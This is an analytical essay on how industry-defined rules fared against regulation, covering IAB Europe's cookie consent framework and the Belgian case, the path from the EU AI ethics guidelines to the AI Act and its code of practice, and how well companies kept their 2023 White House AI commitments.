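Suppose Ana, now living in Brussels, opens a newspaper's website.

1. The newspaper uses a consent management platform, a company that supplies cookie banners. The banner tells Ana which advertising companies want her data and why, using a list that IAB Europe maintains. Rijo (2026), in *Global Vendor List*, counts 953 companies on it and 11 standard purposes, such as building a profile for personalised advertising.
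2. Ana clicks a button. The platform turns her choice into a "consent string", a line of characters that records by number which purposes and companies she has agreed to, and stores it in her browser.
3. The newspaper sells the advertising space next to the article in an automated auction as the page loads. The bidders receive data about Ana together with the string.
4. Each bidder looks for its own number in the string. If Ana has agreed, the bidder may use her data, and otherwise it should not.

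Bidders never see the consent banner, so they can't tell from a consent string whether the website got it by tricking users or by asking them honestly.

The framework also let companies use data without asking for consent. The GDPR allows some processing on the ground of "legitimate interest", such as a firm's freedom to run its business. A company that relies on consent needs Ana to say yes, while one that relies on legitimate interest can proceed until she objects. If Ana reads the article and ignores the banner, only the second company can build a profile of her, as long as the banner disclosed its claim of legitimate interest.

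Europe's data protection regulators had jointly advised that legitimate interest was not an appropriate ground for tracking, profiling and advertising, as Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) point out in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* IAB Europe nevertheless let companies claim legitimate interest for personalised advertising until 2023.

### What the banners recorded

Because consent strings have a published format, outsiders can compare them with what a visitor clicked. In September 2019, Matte and colleagues visited 22,949 European websites, found 1,426 that used the framework, and read their strings. On 141 of these sites (9.9%), the platform had recorded consent before the visitor did anything.

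They then tested the banners on 560 of the sites by hand. On 38 they found no way to refuse, and on another 14 the banner was missing or broken. Of the remaining 508 sites, 236 had preselected options, and 27 recorded consent to all five purposes then in use even though the researchers had refused. Of the 560 sites, 304 (54%) had at least one suspected violation.

The researchers call these violations "suspected" because only a court can confirm them. They were also cautious in counting ignored refusals, leaving out strings that recorded only some of the five purposes, since a company might have claimed legitimate interest for those.

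Vague law can't explain most of these results. The GDPR's explanatory text already ruled out pre-ticked boxes, and IAB Europe's policy required platforms to record consent only after "a clear affirmative action". Platforms that recorded consent before a user clicked were therefore breaking both the law and the industry's rule.

Nouwens and colleagues examined banners from five leading suppliers on 680 of the 10,000 most popular British websites, also in September 2019. They checked three minimum conditions: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be pre-ticked. Only 80 sites (11.8%) met all three. About a third counted actions such as scrolling, or just visiting the site, as consent, and only 12.6% made it as easy to reject as to accept. The researchers chose banners by supplier, so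 their figures cover the banner market, not just the framework.

Even a banner that met all three conditions might not inform anyone. Naming every company that receives data satisfies one legal requirement, but it produces a text that almost nobody will read. Sites that listed these companies named a median of 315. Where sites described the companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, about half an hour's reading.

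Websites had a commercial reason to interpret the law loosely. In a small experiment with 40 people in the United States, most of them university-educated, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from a banner's first page raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Reject buttons have become more common since then. Dimova and colleagues used web archives to follow 2,479 European sites that had a banner continuously from September 2018 to September 2024. The share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the software failed to flag some banners that had no reject button.

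The researchers credit regulators and website owners for the improvement, and find that consent platforms contributed little. One of the researchers works for the French regulator, CNIL, but the French data support the conclusion. Compliance in France rose sharply in early 2022, just after CNIL penalised Google and Meta for making it harder to reject cookies than to accept them. It had not jumped when CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or when the grace period ended in 2021. Across countries, however, compliance was more closely correlated with published guidance than with the number of enforcement cases. Countries whose regulators publish guidance may differ in other ways, so the French sequence seems more informative about what makes websites comply.

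### What the regulator and the courts held

The Belgian data protection authority (DPA) led the case against IAB Europe, after complaints that began in 2019. In February 2022 it fined the association €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan for complying with the GDPR. The DPA treated IAB Europe as a "controller", an organisation that helps decide why and how personal data is used and is therefore legally responsible for it. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the DPA found that IAB Europe had no legal basis for its processing, had not assessed the risks to people's data and had not appointed a data protection officer. Allen & Overy report that the DPA also ordered IAB Europe to stop participants from relying on legitimate interest and to audit them strictly.

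IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 (case C-604/22), and the Market Court gave its judgment on 14 May 2025.

| | Belgian DPA, 2022 | EU Court of Justice, 2024 | Market Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the consent string personal data? | Yes | Yes, since a link to something like an IP address can identify the user | Yes |
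| Is IAB Europe jointly responsible for the strings? | Yes | Yes, subject to checks by the Belgian court | Yes |
| Is it also responsible for what happens to the data in the auction? | Yes | Not automatically | No |
| Penalty | €250,000 and a compliance plan | None, as the court only interpreted the law | €250,000 |

The Court of Justice's ruling matters for other trade bodies. The court held that an organisation like IAB Europe can be a joint controller because it sets the rules, even though it has no access to the personal data its members process. But Freshfields note that the court limited this responsibility to processing that IAB Europe had influenced.

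In May 2025, the Market Court annulled the Belgian DPA's decision against IAB Europe on procedural grounds and rejected the finding that IAB Europe was responsible for processing within the auction system. But the court replaced the decision with its own. The DPA's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) stresses that the judgment confirmed both the infringements and the fine.

Both sides claimed victory. IAB Europe (2025) said the court had confirmed its "limited role". In MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025), Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said the decision showed that the consent system "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans". MediaPost's headline is broader than the judgment, which concerned version 2.0 of the framework, a version IAB Europe had replaced two years earlier. The court also left open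 what the other companies in the advertising chain have to do, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising*.

### How the framework changed

IAB Europe changed the framework while the case was under way. Version 2.2, introduced in May 2023, stopped companies from claiming legitimate interest for personalised advertising and content, though they could still claim it for some other purposes. This was less than the DPA had ordered in 2022. The appeals had suspended the compliance plan, so no court had yet forced IAB Europe to make the change, but the DPA's decision probably influenced it.

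Version 2.3, compulsory since 1 March 2026, fixed an ambiguity that had remained in the string for years. Under the previous version, a zero next to a company's number could mean either that Ana had objected to its claim of legitimate interest or that the banner had never mentioned the company. The difference matters for purposes such as fraud prevention, which users can't refuse under the framework. A company could still use Ana's data for fraud prevention if she had objected, but not if the banner hadn't mentioned the company. IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025) explains that the string must now record which companies the banner disclosed.

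### What the industry's definition gained and cost

The main gain was fast adoption. By October 2019, 550 advertising companies and 117 consent platforms had registered with the framework, before many national regulators had published guidelines on cookie banners.

The framework brought less uniformity than it appears to have. Every participant used the same purposes and the same format for the consent string, while national regulators disagreed with one another. Italy's regulator even discouraged websites from giving "accept" and "reject" equal status. But the version of the framework that Matte and colleagues studied did not specify how the banner should look. Each website still decided how to ask for consent, which is where the GDPR's requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" mattered most.

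Legitimate interest is the clearest case of a company definition that was laxer than the regulators'. The framework allowed companies to rely on it for personalised advertising for about five years. The dispute lasted about six years, from the first complaints to the Market Court's judgment. A regulator rejected the industry's definition, but the industry kept using the framework in the meantime.

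Web users suffered much of the harm. Companies received their data based on consent they had not given or had refused, and a later judgment can't easily retrieve that data from every bidder in an auction. Website owners also suffered some of the harm, because regulators usually pursued them rather than the platforms that supplied their banners. IAB Europe's fine comes to about €260 for each company now on its list. By comparison, CNIL's fines in cookie cases total €645 million. DG CNECT's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, finds that much of the market's innovation has developed out of line with the aims of EU privacy law.

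It's unclear whether Europeans would have been better off without the framework. Websites would still have wanted consent, and regulators would still have had few resources. In 2024, only 26.69% of banners that did not come from a known platform had a reject option, compared with 55.16% for Cookiebot and 49.19% for OneTrust, two of the largest suppliers. Sites that pay for a banner may care more about complying, but the figures still give little reason to think that thousands of websites interpreting the GDPR separately would have protected people better. Regulators might have done so by issuing a precise definition in 2018 and backing it with fines.

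### The EU proposal to change the cookie rules

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to reduce the need for consent banners through a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. One article would have required websites to honour a consent signal from the browser, similar to Do Not Track but legally binding.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed that article in June 2026. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners") that the removal followed intensive lobbying. The campaign group noyb links to a paper in which Google lobbied against the article, but the paper does not show that Google's arguments decided the outcome.

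On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Websites would still need consent for most cookies, but not for six listed purposes, including counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements chosen only to match the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again.

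None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Parliament could still restore the browser signal. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts a position. It expects to do so in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

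## From the EU's AI ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The EU published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, two years before it proposed a binding law, the AI Act. With cookies, the law came first and the advertising industry then interpreted it. Google and Microsoft commented at both stages of the AI process, which makes it possible to compare what they said about broad principles with what they said about specific legal clauses, and then to check which clauses survived. No other case comes as close to testing whether undefined ethics language affects later law.

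### How the guidelines lost their red lines

In mid-2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write the guidelines. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements for it, including transparency, fairness and accountability. Some of the advice is fairly specific. For example, Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* cites the advice that developers should assess, before building a system, how it might affect rights such as free expression. But companies could ignore all of this advice without penalty.

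The group had originally asked two members to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope had made sure the term was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

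The published draft of December 2018 shows the text partway through this change. The expert group, or AI HLEG, listed the four subjects as "critical concerns" and admitted that its members disagreed about how worrying they were. The draft was also inconsistent about scoring, since one passage said governments should never systematically score citizens, while another called for openness about how the scoring worked and, ideally, a way to opt out. More than 500 comments followed. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, warned that a "negative tone" could put students off careers in AI. The final guidelines kept the subjects only as examples of concerns, and Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* notes that they said more than the draft about reconciling competing ethical requirements. Metzinger complained that everything had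 become negotiable.

Metzinger's account is first-hand, but he lost the argument he describes. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares his disappointment but isn't an independent witness, because he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group also left out. The group's membership makes the account plausible. Slides by Metzinger (2019) show that 23 of the 52 members came from companies, and Klöver and Fanta count 26 when they include lobby groups. Industry wasn't responsible for every deletion, though. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave unless the group removed a section on the long-term risks of very intelligent systems.

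Metzinger defined "ethics washing" as holding debates about ethics in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The group writing the guidelines was also supposed to recommend laws, but it suspended that work in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta point out that this delay gave companies more time before binding rules. The suspension doesn't show that anyone planned the delay, since a group with nine months to write ethics guidelines could easily have run late without any lobbying.

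The red lines returned in the Commission's 2021 proposal as a list of prohibited practices, and the Act covers most of Metzinger and Bergmann's subjects in some form.

| Proposed red line | What the adopted Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Bans scores based on social behaviour or personal traits if they lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Identifying people by facial recognition | Bans live identification in public places by police, with exceptions such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes |
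| AI that conceals what it is | Requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the Act excludes military uses |

These rules have exceptions that Metzinger's "non-negotiable" lines would not have had. Still, the companies that got the term deleted from a voluntary document did not keep the prohibitions out of the law. Microsoft now says it has incorporated the prohibited practices into a company-wide policy. The prohibitions probably became law partly because of a change of leadership. In July 2019, three months after the guidelines came out, Ursula von der Leyen was seeking election as Commission president and promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. In that time she instead delivered a discussion paper, the February 2020 White Paper. Two ethicists from the expert group called it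 "Too vague, too soon" in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background.

### The same words in 84 documents

The EU's guidelines were among many published on AI ethics. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) surveyed 84 documents from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, fairness or justice in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered and who should act on them. The term "responsible AI" was common, but hardly any document defined responsibility. Some assigned it to developers and others to whole institutions or industries.

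Companies' own principles were even more alike. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) identified 24 companies that built their own AI and had publicly committed to principles. Nineteen had written their own, and the other five had joined the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded group with a shared list. All 19 mentioned fairness or bias, 18 transparency or explainability, and 17 safety or security. De Laat warns that a word like "transparency" can be interpreted in many ways. A bank that rejects a loan application could explain how its model works in general, name the factors that counted most, or tell the applicant that another €3,000 of income would have changed the result. The bank could call any of these explanations transparent, although only the last tells the applicant what to do next.

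De Laat quotes members of the expert group as saying that they supported the overall framework of the guidelines but did "not necessarily agree with every single statement in the document".

### What changed when a law was on the table

Surveys of principles can show that people use the same words, but not whether they would still agree once those words had legal consequences. *Talking Past Each Other?* (Evers, 2024) examined this by comparing what the Commission, Google and Microsoft published on voluntary ethics and on binding law between 2017 and June 2023. The sources on voluntary ethics included ethics guidelines, company principles, blogs and progress reports. The sources on binding law were mainly the Commission's 2021 proposal and the companies' responses to official consultations.

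Evers judged agreement in wording by checking whether the three named the same principles, and agreement in meaning by looking at how each described a principle, what arguments it used and whose interests those arguments reflected. The study focused on transparency and fairness because privacy and safety overlap with other EU laws.

| | Voluntary stage: Commission | Voluntary stage: companies | Companies' response to the proposed law |
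|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain the system and the business model behind it, document the data, and tell people when they are dealing with AI | Microsoft: be open about how and why you use AI, and about its limits. Google: no separate principle, but some commitments elsewhere | Regulators should not have the access to data and source code that the Commission wanted |
| Fairness | Reduce bias and discrimination, and avoid unfair market practices such as price collusion | Reduce bias, mostly through better engineering | The data requirements are unrealistic, and the law should judge results instead |

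Evers found that while the rules were voluntary, the Commission, Google and Microsoft agreed strongly in wording and a fair amount in meaning. All three treated unfairness mainly as a technical fault that engineers could fix. But the Commission saw voluntary rules as preparation for a law, while the companies thought they were enough. This difference hardly mattered until the Commission announced that it wanted to legislate. All three then supported rules that became stricter as the risk increased, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. The Commission wanted one law for all sectors that prescribed how companies should handle their data and systems. Google and Microsoft preferred separate rules for each sector and targets that companies could meet in their own way.

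The earlier agreement was therefore real in some respects and only apparent in others. Evers admits that the companies' statements on transparency were so abstract that nobody could tell whether they agreed with the Commission, which is a reason to be wary of the finding that the three largely shared a meaning. If Microsoft says people should "understand" AI systems and the Commission says regulators should be able to trace how they work, the two statements are compatible, but so are many statements that mean different things, and silence about source code doesn't show agreement on it.

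The comparison also treats the 2019 guidelines as the Commission's view, although an expert group that included a Google employee wrote them. The group's membership may explain some of the similarity between Google and "the Commission", a possibility Evers doesn't discuss.

The study has other, more obvious limits. Evers covered only two companies, and no second analyst checked the choice or grouping of passages. The study also compared company principles with consultation responses, which are different kinds of document. A list of values would not normally discuss errors in a dataset, but a company responding to a consultation on a clause about errors almost has to. The companies may have had the same preferences all along, or may have formed them only when they read the proposal. Evers accepts that the study can't prove that the proposal caused the change, but it does show that shared principles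 were a poor guide to how companies would react to a law.

### Two clauses from proposal to law

The two sharpest disputes concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 of the proposal required companies to train and test these systems on data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Google replied that this demanded "a level of perfection that is not technically feasible". Microsoft called the requirement unworkable in some cases and inadequate in others. Developers can't always detect the mistakes people make when they report facts about themselves, for example, and error-free data doesn't guarantee a fair system.

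Article 64 gave regulators full access to the data, and to the source code if they needed it to check compliance. Both companies objected, citing security, privacy, trade secrets and technical difficulty. Google argued that developers would have to keep personal data they would otherwise delete under the GDPR, and that criminals might exploit the systems used to share it.

Evers's study ends with the proposal. The later drafts show what happened to the clauses.

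| Text | Quality of data | Regulators' access to data | Regulators' access to source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "Free of errors and complete" | Full | If necessary to check compliance, on a reasoned request |
| Council, December 2022 | The same, but only "to the best extent possible" | Full, but limited to what regulators need | As above, and only if other checks have proved insufficient |
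| Parliament, June 2023 | "Appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible | Full access to relevant data, on a reasoned request | None, but access to the trained model as a last resort |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", given the system's purpose | As in the Council's text | As in the Council's text |

The companies got much of what they wanted on data quality. Suppose a developer trains recruitment software on 100,000 old job applications, 200 of which contain a mistake. Under the 2021 wording, the developer would be in breach however carefully it had checked, but under the adopted wording it can argue that it removed as many mistakes as it could. The adopted wording is more reasonable, since hardly anyone could have met the original requirement, but it is harder to enforce because two auditors with the same evidence might well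 disagree about whether the developer could have removed more.

Microsoft's suggested alternative, a legal test of whether a system offers "a similar quality of service" to different groups, has a similar weakness. If the recruitment software wrongly rejected 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women, an auditor could easily measure both rates, but somebody would have to decide how far apart they could be and still count as similar.

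The companies may not have caused the change. The introductory text of the Commission's own proposal already said that data should be "sufficiently" representative and complete for the system's purpose, so legislators could have taken the softer wording from there. The original requirement was also so strict that they probably would have noticed the problem without Google pointing it out.

The companies mostly failed to limit regulators' access to their data and source code. Regulators can still demand the data, and can see the source code if documents and tests are not enough. The Act protects trade secrets through confidentiality rules, but it does not let a company refuse access just to protect them.

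There is little evidence that the companies' ethical principles helped them on either clause. Their reported arguments were about feasibility, security and privacy, and a company with no published principles could have made all of them. Their support for "transparency" did not make it harder for them to oppose Article 64 either, because the word had never committed them to opening their source code.

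### A promise used against a clause

By 2023 the argument had moved to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many tasks. Parliament wanted to impose duties on all of them. On 11 September 2023, during the final negotiations, Microsoft sent a list of requested changes, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Microsoft did not ask to change the clause on errors in data or the one on regulators' access, perhaps because both had already been softened. Several of its requests concerned single words.

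| Parliament's text | Microsoft's request | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| "Extensive" technical documentation | "Appropriate" documentation, with protection for trade secrets | Minimum contents listed in annexes, with protection for trade secrets |
| Reduce "reasonably foreseeable" risks | Reduce "identified" risks | Applies to the most capable models, and still counts "reasonably foreseeable" effects |
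| Involve independent experts | Remove | No such duty in the articles |
| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Remove | Kept, and extended to all training content |
| Notify the authorities before treating a listed use as not high-risk | Keep a record and show it on request | As Microsoft asked, plus entry in a public register |

Changing "reasonably foreseeable" to "identified" would have let developers reduce their duties by investigating less. If the invented company Larch never checked whether its model helps people break into hospital networks, it wouldn't have identified that risk and so would have no duty to reduce it. Microsoft defended the change on the grounds that a model's developer can't foresee everything its customers will build. That is true, but the word "reasonably" already excludes risks a developer couldn't be expected to foresee.

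Changing "extensive" to "appropriate" would have replaced one vague word with another that was easier for the company to satisfy. Legislators instead listed the required contents, so an official can now check a company's documents against the list. Microsoft sometimes wanted more precise language. It complained that nobody had said who would qualify as an "independent expert", and it asked for a definition of "AI component" so that developers of free software would know whether the Act applied to them. British food companies later wanted a definition of "identifiable".

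The request about independent experts is the best evidence of displacement in this case. Microsoft wrote that it had already committed to arranging access for outside experts to audit "new and highly capable" models it might develop. It then argued that a legal requirement covering all foundation models would be disproportionate. Microsoft cited this voluntary commitment before anyone knew the outcome, and the clause it opposed disappeared. The commitment was also vague, because Microsoft did not specify how to determine which models count as highly capable, how much access the experts would have, or what would happen if they found something alarming.

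Even so, other explanations are at least as good. In the same passage Microsoft argued that there were too few qualified auditors, which was a reasonable concern in 2023. In November that year, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. France and Germany had AI companies to protect. The final Act was a compromise, with light duties for most general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Microsoft's commitment may have helped make the compromise acceptable, but its list of requests can't show that.

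Another explanation doesn't depend on lobbying. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, compares responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the adopted Act. Proposals about oversight and administrative responsibility were more visible in the final text than broad claims about values or economic strategy. Lake suggests that the EU's legislative process filters out ideas that officials can't turn into enforceable duties. Such a filter would remove vague ethical language whoever proposed it, including civil society groups. This fits the expectation that vagueness hinders conversion, although Lake presents the filter only as a plausible explanation.

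### What news reports and company statements add

Critics see a much broader pattern of corporate influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can shape regulation to serve their own interests, including lobbying, bribery and ethics washing. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

The total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum, in a set deliberately focused on corporate influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The forum articles averaged about 3.2 instances each and the Reuters articles 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Lobbying mostly happens in private, and a news agency reports it when somebody obtains the documents,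 so the Reuters figure is weak evidence that companies rarely lobbied during the final negotiations on the Act.

The categories were also hard to apply. Two people coded each article independently, and their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, the two lists had no mechanism in common. The coders then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. The final count is therefore more careful than these figures suggest, but another team might well arrive at a different number.

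The news coverage can show which arguments reached the public. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Arguments for self-regulation through pledges and codes were among the less common. If the coverage reflects the real debate, companies and their allies relied more on warnings about lost growth than on promises to behave well. Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and can't link its findings to regulatory outcomes, but they also urge policymakers to treat corporate influence as an emergency.

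De Laat's study of 24 companies gives a more favourable picture. About ten of them had publicly said that AI needed government regulation as well as self-regulation, mostly for high-risk uses. Three of the largest had also taken worthwhile steps to put their principles into practice, such as releasing free software tools, and de Laat thinks they were not merely ethics washing.

The two studies can be reconciled, because a company can sincerely want a law and still fight over what goes into it. In *A Balancing Act* (2021), Microsoft offered to help the EU adopt AI safely and saw room for stronger protections against police use of remote biometric identification. In the same consultation, it opposed regulators' access to its source code. A promise to support regulation is itself undefined, because it could mean support for a strict law or a weak one. De Laat's finding therefore counts only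 against the idea that companies published principles to prevent any law at all.

### The code of practice and the postponed rules

The Act left many details about general-purpose models to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from companies, civil society and others. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must still show this in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

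The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, and some of its terms are precise. The Act defines a "serious incident", and the code sets deadlines for reporting one. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. An investigator with the company's records could check whether it met the deadlines.

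Other definitions in the code depend on the industry's own judgment. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which can include following best practice. "Best practice" means what developers of models with systemic risk accept as best. Each company also sets its own criteria for the most important term, "acceptable" risk. It must describe measurable levels of risk and justify which levels it accepts in a safety framework, the kind of document many developers had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. It must then hold back any model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The code thus delegates the definition to companies, but the Commission's AI Office receives each framework and can challenge it.

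The code also brought back a requirement to use independent experts. Signatories must have outside evaluators assess a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. Microsoft signed the code in 2025, accepting a narrower version of the duty it had opposed in 2023.

Other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Its refusal is some evidence that the code imposes substantive requirements. Birhane and colleagues repeat the criticism that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks;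 and harmful manipulation. Companies only have to consider the risks on a longer list, which includes threats to fundamental rights.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. As a result, the clause on errors in data, which Google and Microsoft disputed in 2021, will not bind developers of recruitment software until more than eight years after the ethics guidelines were published. The amendments did not postpone the main duties on general-purpose models.

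The Commission justified the delay mainly by saying that technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies were supposed to define the Act's broader requirements in detail, and Microsoft, in its 2023 paper, expected the relevant standards in early 2025. The Act's open wording contributed to the delay because companies could reasonably say they didn't yet know what it required. But the Commission was also under pressure to make Europe more competitive by cutting regulation, and it might have postponed the rules even if the standards had arrived on time.

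## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments and what companies did

In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. In May 2024, 16 companies made another set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Both sets mix vague promises with fairly precise ones, as the American alcohol codes do, so we can compare how the same companies treated each kind.

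### Eight promises to the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but nothing stopped a company from citing them as a reason to delay those regulations.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 signatories on each promise.

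| | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| 2 | Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| 5 | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
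| 6 | Publish what their models can and can't do, and what they are suitable for | 64% |
| 7 | Prioritise research on risks to society | 55% |
| 8 | Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

The fourth promise is fairly specific and the seventh is very vague when judged by the six elements that made Larch's promise decidable.

| Element | Fourth: reward outsiders | Seventh: risks to society |
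|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each company that signed | Each company that signed |
| Action | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, or add AI to an existing bounty programme | "Generally" empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children |
| Threshold | Any such programme counts | None |
| Evidence | None required, but outsiders can't claim a prize they haven't heard of | None |
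| Deadline | Immediately | Immediately |
| Consequence | None | None |

Outsiders could check whether a company has a bounty programme, but to judge whether the company "advances privacy" they would first have to agree on what that involves. The fourth promise is still easy to meet, since a single $50 prize would satisfy it.

Where the July 2023 text refers to particular models, the bounty promise covers only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the promise covers nearly every major model released since 2024, or it could mean the day of release, in which case a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never owes a bounty. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

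### How Wang and colleagues scored the promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage of the text. Two researchers independently answered every question for each of 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%).

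The two researchers had agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. About half of the final answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. Their agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

The researchers had to add a lot to the commitments. For example, they turned the seventh into four questions and decided for themselves what would count as a yes.

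| Does the company ... | What counted | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Empower its trust and safety team? | Naming the team and showing that it has the resources or authority to deal with risks | 2 |
| Advance AI safety research? | Producing research or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 |
| Advance privacy? | Reducing privacy risks in what models generate or in how the company stores users' data | 10 |
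| Protect children? | Acting against child sexual abuse material, for example with a child-protection group | 11 |

That makes 35 passes out of 64, or 55%. Other reasonable criteria would have given a different figure. Adobe described its AI ethics engineering team but failed the first question because it didn't show that the team had any power. Meta passed the last question because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues decided to credit any constructive step, whatever else the company did. They doubt that commitments this broad are meaningful.

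Companies also interpreted the commitments in their own favour. Meta said it had kept the commitment to share information by publishing facts about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. The commitment refers to sharing "among companies and governments" and doesn't say whether publication is enough, so neither reading is clearly wrong.

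### Why the scores measure disclosure

A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored zero. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so the other scores partly measure how much companies chose to reveal. If Larch and a rival protected their model weights in the same way, but only Larch described its protections online, Larch could score 100% and the rival 0%.

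This matters most for the commitment on model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 23%, apparently because they give Palantir full marks in one table and none in the text.) A company has good reason to keep details of its security private, since they could help thieves steal the weights. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company met it using public information, so complete silence wasn't necessary. Some of the zeros are also unfair because several signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

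The scores also can't show what the promises changed. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, or comparable companies that never signed. They looked for actions dating back to the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Adobe earned a point for forming the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019.

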